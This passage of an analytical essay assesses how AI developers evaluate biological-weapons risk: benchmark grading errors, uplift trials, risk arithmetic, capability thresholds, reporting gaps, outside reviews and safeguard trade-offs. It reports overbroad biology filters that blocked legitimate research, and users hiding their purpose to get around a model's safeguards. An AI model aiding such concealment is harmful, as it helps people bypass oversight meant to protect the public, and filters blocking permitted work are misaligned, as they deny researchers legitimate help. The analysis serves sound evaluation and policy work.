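The category figures are also inconsistent with the paper's own rule. In attack enhancement, 5.6% of answers reached the hazard threshold and 33.3% reached the completeness threshold. An answer must reach at least one of those thresholds to pass the "either" measure, so at most 38.9% could have passed. The paper reports 94.4%, which is also the category's figure for accuracy. The team probably counted an answer if any one of the three ratings was high, instead of requiring accuracy and completeness together.

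That mistake would explain why every category gets an F for "either" while the model as a whole gets a C. The overall figure of 47.6% fits the stated rule and the other overall results, so it is more trustworthy than the category figures. The mistake does not affect the combined score.

Another discrepancy involves the table that converts percentages into letter grades. In the trial, 42.3% of answers passed the lower threshold for completeness. The paper grades this as a C, but under the printed table it would be an F. The published grades fit the table if its columns for the two thresholds are swapped. That would also make more sense, because more answers pass a lower threshold, so a given percentage there should earn a milder grade.

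The distinction matters because Ackerman and colleagues average the grades for "either", "both" and the combined score into a final report card, which gives the model a B+ at the lower threshold and an A− at the higher one. With the columns as printed, the grades at the lower threshold would be F, B and B, which average to about a C. The designers suggest that a developer could treat a C or worse at that threshold as a reason not to release a model. An evaluator who followed the printed table could reach the opposite decision from the same ratings.

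### Uplift without a comparison group

The trial had no control group, so the experts did not rate any answers that people had found using only the internet. When Ackerman and colleagues built the benchmark, they kept prompts that ordinary search could not easily answer, so they reason that a highly rated answer from the model implies at least some uplift.

That inference is weaker where the information was merely slow to find. Based on the percentages, 44 of the 124 worrying answers were to prompts of that kind, and a patient searcher might have matched many of them. Only 12 were to prompts where the information might not have been on the web.

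The search check also doesn't measure how much better the model did than web search. The model's answers averaged 4.75 for completeness, but nobody knows how answers assembled from web pages would have scored. The team could find out by mixing search-based answers with the model's and having experts rate both without knowing which was which. Liu and colleagues include precisely specified human baselines in their design principles for this kind of benchmark, because evaluators need them to judge what a new model adds.

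The acceptance rating has a different weakness, since the experts had to guess how users would behave. According to the main text, they estimated whether a general user would accept the answer, but the question printed in the appendix is whether the experts would accept it themselves. A microbiologist might reject an answer that a beginner would believe, or accept a short answer that a beginner couldn't follow. The average of 81 could therefore reflect the experts' own standards rather than users' behaviour.

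Three members of the B3 team have since helped run a trial that does have control groups. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had people with limited scientific training write attack plans in four fields, including biology. In biology, 90 participants began with only ordinary web search and 49 with an unreleased model. Half of the 90 later revised their plans with the model's help. Experts rated each stage without knowing which plans had involved the model.

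This design separated operations from biology more clearly than RAND's 2024 exercise did. Technical experts rated the science, while specialists in terrorism, policing or intelligence judged whether each stage would succeed and whether the authorities would stop it. The participants did not choose the agent or the target, so the trial did not test those decisions.

Gupta and colleagues found no material uplift in biology, but their standard was demanding. An improvement counted only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale, both for people who started with the model and for those who used it to revise a plan. The result is still better evidence about uplift than the B3 trial can provide, though it concerns a different model and whole plans instead of separate answers.

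The trial also gives a reason for caution about comparing B3's categories. Technical experts put the average chance of successfully delivering the weapon at 7% for biology plans made with the model, while operational experts put it at 25% for the same plans. If operational specialists rated B3's answers on target selection and biologists rated those on production, some of the difference between the categories could come from who rated them.

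### Later use and the cost of repeating the trial

B3 appears to have no published second run, on the original model or any other. *BioVeil MATRIX* and *BioSecBench-Refusal* cite the framework but use other tests.

Amazon works with Nemesys Insights, but *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) does not mention B3. Its automated biology benchmarks include WMDP, ProtocolQA, the Virology Capabilities Test and another test of laboratory protocols. The paper also describes a Nemesys trial with nearly 800 participants. This may be the trial Gupta and colleagues later reported, since both found uplift only in the radiological field. Developers may have run B3 privately, but without public results it is unclear whether the model in the first trial was typical.

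The need for expert raters may be one obstacle. Ackerman and colleagues say B3 takes longer to mark than a multiple-choice test but requires far fewer resources than red-teaming. If an expert spent three minutes on each answer, 300 answers would take 15 hours. At that rate, three experts rating all 1,228 answers would need about 184 hours in total, and a developer would have to repeat the work for every new model.

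AI graders could reduce that cost. RAND's *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* describes a system that graded written instructions for common laboratory procedures against experts' criteria. In preliminary checks, it scored answers about as well as human experts did, although RAND says a more rigorous study is needed. B3 responses would be harder to grade because the prompts have no reference answers and experts may disagree about operational advice. Before relying on an AI grader for another model, researchers could check whether it agrees in each category with the 15 experts' ratings from the first trial.

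## How does partial coverage affect safety decisions about models?

A developer decides how strongly to safeguard a model by judging the risk of an attack, which depends only partly on biology. A calculation with invented numbers shows how a technical test could lead the developer to overestimate or underestimate that risk.

### Multiplying the parts of the risk

Suppose the expected number of successful attacks per year is the product of four numbers:

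potential actors × chance of an attempt × chance of technical success × chance of operational success

If 1,000 potential actors each have a 1% chance of making an attempt in a given year, there will be about ten attempts per year. If each attempt has a 5% chance of technical success and a 10% chance of operational success, the expected number of successful attacks per year is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.05, or one every 20 years. The table shows what happens if a new AI model triples the chance of technical success, and what happens if it also doubles the chance of operational success and raises the number of attempts by half.

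| Invented case | Attempts per year | Technical success | Operational success | Successful attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | 10 | 5% | 10% | 0.05 |
| Technical help only | 10 | 15% | 10% | 0.15 |
| Technical and operational help, more attempts | 15 | 15% | 20% | 0.45 |

In the last case, even a perfect technical test would detect only a threefold increase when the risk had risen ninefold. The two effects the test missed look modest separately but together triple the risk, as much as the technical help does. A developer that had promised stronger safeguards for a fivefold increase would not add them.

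The formula counts attacks and ignores their size, so an attack that harms five people counts as much as one that starts a pandemic.

### When a technical score overstates the risk

A higher test score does not always mean a higher chance of technical success. Suppose a group needs both correct instructions and a working laboratory. Out of 100 groups, 30 can find the instructions, but only five of those 30 can set up the laboratory. A model then raises the number of groups with correct instructions to 90. If none of the 60 additional groups can set up a laboratory, still only five succeed. Active Site's novices faced a similar bottleneck when AI seemed to help them with cell culture but not with DNA assembly.

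The formula also treats technical and operational success as unrelated, although the same groups may be good at both. Suppose the 5% of groups that can do the science are well organised and have a 50% chance of operational success, while the rest have about an 8% chance. The average is still 10%, but the expected number of successful attacks without the model is 10 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.25 per year. If the model triples technical success by helping typical members of the other 95%, these newcomers add 10 × 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.08 attacks per year, which raises the total by only about a third.

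If the model also raised these newcomers' chance of operational success to 50%, they would add 0.5 attacks per year instead of 0.08. Most of the added risk would then come from operational help, which a biology test does not measure.

Developers cannot judge whether a risk is tolerable from the ratio alone, even if it is correct. If the chance of operational success in the first example were 0.1% instead of 10%, tripling the chance of technical success would raise the expected number of attacks from 0.0005 to 0.0015 per year, or about one attack every 670 years.

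A developer therefore also needs to state how much risk it will accept. Stelling and colleagues argue that a safety policy should express this limit as a probability and a severity, then explain why a given test result would mean the risk stays below it. All twelve companies they assessed scored below 25% on defining such a limit. Many of the policies used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no way to measure them.

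### How three developers decide

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a threshold for models that could help attackers with limited expertise or resources. Anthropic calls its threshold CB-1, for "chemical and biological". The definition summarised here comes from *CB Threat Models*, part of a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The entries for OpenAI and Google DeepMind draw on the documents and reviews described in earlier sections.

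| Developer | Threshold | Published evidence | Operational planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds to create or obtain, and deploy, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Automated biology tests, red-team exercises, and trials of planning and protocol writing | Probably part of the planning trials, but the full marking criteria are undisclosed |
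| OpenAI | High: meaningful help for novices to create known severe threats | Four laboratory benchmarks, red-team exercises, outside testing and laboratory trials | Not in the four benchmarks |
| Google DeepMind | A "critical capability level" that refers to actors with low to medium resources | Mostly question-and-answer tests in 2025, and a red-team exercise on Gemini 3 Pro | The red-team exercise extended to production and release |

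OpenAI's wording covers only creating a weapon, while Anthropic's threshold covers obtaining and deploying one, both of which require operational work. Anthropic therefore needs operational evidence to apply its definition fully, and outsiders cannot tell how much of that evidence it has.

Several current models have reached these lower thresholds, or their developers treat them as if they had. Anthropic treats Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities and gave it the same chemical and biological protections as Claude Opus 5. OpenAI treats GPT-6 Astra as High. New evidence that these models help novices with operations would not change either classification, but it could change which requests the safeguards cover. Similar evidence could change the classification of a weaker model whose biology scores keep it below the threshold.

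Anthropic's next threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons and more expert attackers. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' policies, reports in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that the old description focused on assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". To meet the new one, a model must be able to "functionally substitute" for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists the updated threshold among the changes to its policy.

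Anthropic calls the new wording a clarification, but on a plain reading it sets a higher threshold. A model that halved the time an expert team needed would assist the team but might not replace any of its members. The emphasis on specialist expertise also draws attention to the science, but a model that helped the same team organise itself and avoid discovery could raise the risk without replacing a scientist.

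Stelling and colleagues warn that when a company doesn't explain its changes, outsiders struggle to tell a legitimate revision from a weakened commitment. Anthropic publishes dated notes on its revisions. In April 2026, for example, it clarified two passages after readers questioned the wording. But the notes give the company's own view of whether a change is significant, and readers still have to compare the old and new versions.

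According to *Section 2* of the same third-party notes, since February 2026 Anthropic has also relied less on whether a model is above or below a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk, which it publishes in regular reports covering all its models. Such an assessment can include operations and decisions even where no benchmark exists. It also leaves more to the company's judgement, so outsiders may find it harder to say when the company should have acted.

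The August report assesses both the total risk from Anthropic's models and the risk they add to what other companies' models already pose. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) approves of this in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Added risk can be misleading when used as the only measure. If five companies release equally helpful models one after another, each company after the first can truthfully say that its model adds little risk. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and they warn that this could let standards fall across the industry.

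### What developers' reports leave out

Readers can assess these decisions only if developers describe the evidence. Ho and Berg examined company reports in June 2025 and concluded that, for most tests other than public benchmarks, they could do little more than trust the companies. Anthropic described ten biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI described four for o3 and o4-mini. As far as Ho and Berg knew, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not said whether they had done any.

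Ho and Berg accept that some secrecy is needed to avoid information hazards. But the companies also left out details that would be of little use to an attacker, such as the range of possible scores, the methods used to get the best performance from a model, and who carried out the red-teaming. Ho and Berg point out that a developer has a reason to test too little or underreport its findings, because a worrying result can delay a release or lead to more restrictions on the product.

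McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies to design the STREAM standard, which aims to make such omissions easier to spot. Its 28 criteria cover a test's relevance to a threat, its construction, how evaluators ran it, the results, the comparison with humans and the conclusions. They argue that outsiders need this information to avoid being too cautious or not cautious enough.

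In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria in their summary, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were at best partly met, and seven were not met by any report. Individual tests met a smaller share of the criteria. The best-documented test in the Gemini report at least partly met only five of the 19 that applied to it.

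Some omissions changed how the results looked. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with its own earlier models and gave no human baselines. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores, Gemini beat the experts on three tests and roughly matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a single-answer version of the Virology Capabilities Test. Under SecureBio's stricter marking, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report could have concluded that o3 was no improvement on o1.

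Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons, described as testing knowledge of "specific steps of the weaponization pathway". Reed and colleagues could not tell whether the questions asked for facts or required reasoning and planning, though one redacted sample question would have helped.

None of the three reports stated what evidence would have shown its conclusion to be wrong. This is a serious gap in a document that supports a decision, because a developer that interprets a score only after testing can use almost any result to support the decision it already preferred. If the developer says before testing which score would lead it to add safeguards, outsiders can check whether it kept its word.

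STREAM assesses only how well a developer reports its benchmarks, not the quality of the tests. Its current version also excludes uplift trials and red-team exercises, which are the tests most likely to include operational planning. A developer could therefore get full marks for a set of tests that covered only biology, provided it described each one properly. Adding a criterion that developers list the parts of an attack none of their tests cover could reduce this problem.

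### Reviews by outsiders

An outside reviewer who sees the confidential evidence can check things that a public report must leave out. In 2026, Andrew Liu of SecureBio published a review of the chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026). The review's title describes the report as unredacted. SecureBio calls the review the first external one of its kind, in a notice reproduced in Homeland Security Newswire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*.

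*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment of Anthropic's system card for a later model, recommends SecureBio's review as an example to follow. In such a review, an assessor would see all the private data behind a decision, ask follow-up questions and publish conclusions. Without publishing the marking criteria, the assessor could, for example, report what share of the marks in Anthropic's planning trials went to logistics or concealment, which would resolve most of the uncertainty about how much Anthropic's evaluations cover operations.

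However, SecureBio is not a complete outsider, because it helped develop several of the automated tests that Anthropic uses, including long virology tasks and the Virology Capabilities Test, according to *SecureBio*, another page of the notes on Mythos Preview. Its staff probably know the weaknesses of those tests better than anyone else. But biologists who helped design the tests may be less likely to notice missing operational questions than someone who has investigated terrorist groups. A review team that included both would be better able to judge coverage.

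Another section of the February report, on AI systems that automate research, shows that outside review can have practical effects. METR reviewed the section and published an original and an updated review. It expected Anthropic to change the public report along the lines the updated review anticipated.

Anthropic has not made such reviews routine. A trust that helps oversee the company could have requested one for the August report but, according to Mowshowitz, did not.

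The reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 system card had only public evidence and agreed with Anthropic that the model probably did not reach CB-2, but they found the support for that conclusion thin. Most of it came from exercises in which the model failed to show strategic judgement, produce expert-level ideas or give reliable technical guidance. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in these exercises, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

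Anthropic's decision depends partly on strategic judgement, which goes beyond biological knowledge and which its automated biology tests don't measure. However, the evidence about a model's strategic judgement comes from a few people's opinions, and that judgement could improve without any change in the automated scores.

The reviewers also doubted whether one automated test, on designing RNA sequences, had shown what the model could do. They estimate that human participants had two to ten times the resources of the model, whose allowance of a million tokens (units of text) would cost about $50 at the price for Fable 5.1. If a larger allowance would have raised the score, the small budget would partly explain the low result. They were also concerned that Anthropic had shown a near-final version of the model to outside assessors for other risks but had disclosed no such assessment for chemical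 and biological risks.

Government institutes could do some of this work. Ho and Berg suggest that readers might trust the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) more than companies assessing their own products. UK AISI published evaluations of five models in May 2024. Ho and Berg caution that outside evaluations happen less often than company ones, do not always name the models and may not include the newest models before release. The institutes may also privately test how much models help with operations, and could draw on police and intelligence experience to do so. But readers cannot count these tests as coverage unless the institutes disclose which parts of an attack they examined.

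### Acting before the gaps are closed

In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4, narrowly focused on weapons development. It explained that it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education build a weapon, though it had not shown that the model would enable an amateur to do so. Ho and Berg thought the decision was largely justified. Better evidence might have taken months of laboratory work, and the model was ready for release.

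The argument for acting early is strongest when a developer cannot reverse a mistake. McCaslin and colleagues note that this is often true of open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep. A company that controls access to its model can add a filter later, although it cannot take back answers the model has already given.

Recent misuse cases also show the danger of waiting for certainty before acting. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*, one case involved a scientist who used Claude to prepare a grant application for research that could have made a virus more dangerous, though such work can also support vaccine development. Anthropic became more concerned when it found signs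 that the research was for a military body, and blocked the activity without knowing its true purpose.

People in the biological cases had hidden the purpose of their work to get around the safeguards. The signs that worried Anthropic therefore included concealment and an institutional connection as well as the science. Anthropic could have learned from a model's biology score how much the model could help these users, but not who they were or what they were hiding.

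The cases also show why a developer needs to revisit its decisions. Anthropic had applied lighter rules to older models because tests suggested they could not meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous research. It says the same is not true of its newer models.

Safeguards based on weak evidence can also block legitimate work. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with broad biology filters that moved flagged requests to another model. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a revision in August 2026 cut these transfers by about 85%. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards* reports that the model can now handle more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and clinical work. It still passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, so researchers cannot use it for some kinds of biology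 and drug development.

An 85% cut leaves about 15 fallbacks for every 100 before, but it doesn't show what share of all biology requests the filters originally caught. In many cases, users still got a response from another model, which is a smaller loss than a refusal. But the change indicates that much of the original disruption to users was avoidable. Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules with expert advice, then checked that the revised filters still caught harmful content. It could have acted early and still caused fewer problems if it had done more of this work before launch.

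If a developer's tests measure only biology, it will probably build safeguards that filter only biology. Those filters will inconvenience virologists and may do little about requests for help with concealment or logistics. In the pilot in *Guardrails Under Test*, models were much stricter about explosives than about operational security, which suggests that safeguards for other weapons are also too narrow.

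Developers can also leave gaps in the safeguards they have chosen. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes missing filters on chats by people working for the company's suppliers. Anthropic later searched the conversations with a model, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. However, Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026, someone with harmful aims could probably have got a job at one of its suppliers. A biology benchmark could not have revealed that weakness, because the obstacle to gaining access was a hiring process.

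On balance, the case for acting early is stronger for safeguards that a developer can narrow later, as Anthropic did within weeks, than for broad restrictions that nobody plans to review. A developer could reduce the burden of restrictions by setting a review date, saying what evidence would lead it to loosen them, and giving vetted researchers another way to get access, which Anthropic says it is working on.

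### Can expert estimates connect scores to risk?

Expert elicitation is a structured way of asking specialists for numerical estimates. Organisers would describe an adversary, such as a small group with one trained biologist, and show the experts the model's results in tests and trials. They would then ask for the chance of success at each part of the attack, with and without the model. After the experts had compared their reasons and revised their answers, the organisers would combine the estimates and publish the range.

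In a passage of the Claude 4 system card quoted by Ho and Berg, Anthropic says its best estimates of real-world uplift "rely on a probabilistic model". Such a model can include parts of an attack that no benchmark measures. But unless Anthropic publishes the inputs, outsiders cannot tell whether it estimated operations carefully, assumed they stayed the same, or left them out.

The main difficulty is that disagreements about each factor multiply. Suppose experts agree on ten attempts per year but put the chance of technical success anywhere from 2% to 20% and operational success from 1% to 30%. The expected number of successful attacks then ranges from 0.002 to 0.6 per year, a 300-fold difference. An average of these estimates would look precise but hide most of the disagreement.

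The final estimate also depends on which experts assess the plans. In the trial by Gupta and colleagues, operational experts put the chance of successful delivery more than three times as high as technical experts did for the same plans. Choosing one group over the other would therefore change the estimate at least as much as the technical uplift in the first example.

Experts might agree more on how much a model changes the risk than on the level of risk without it. The forecasts for Active Site's trial offer a partial check on estimates of that change. Forecasters overestimated how many of the AI group would finish and expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.25. The observed ratio was below one, but the trial was too small to rule out the forecast. With more such results, organisers could learn which experts forecast well, at least for laboratory work. They have almost no outcomes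 for checking estimates of concealment or of the number of attempts.

Elicitation therefore cannot turn a benchmark score into a reliable number of attacks, but it can show a developer which missing evidence would change its decision. Suppose a developer will accept at most 0.2 expected attacks per year and estimates 0.15 from its technical tests, as in the first example. The total would exceed the limit if operational help raised the chance of operational success by more than a third, from 10% to just over 13%. The developer could then ask experts in operations whether an increase of that size is plausible, and design a trial large enough to detect it.
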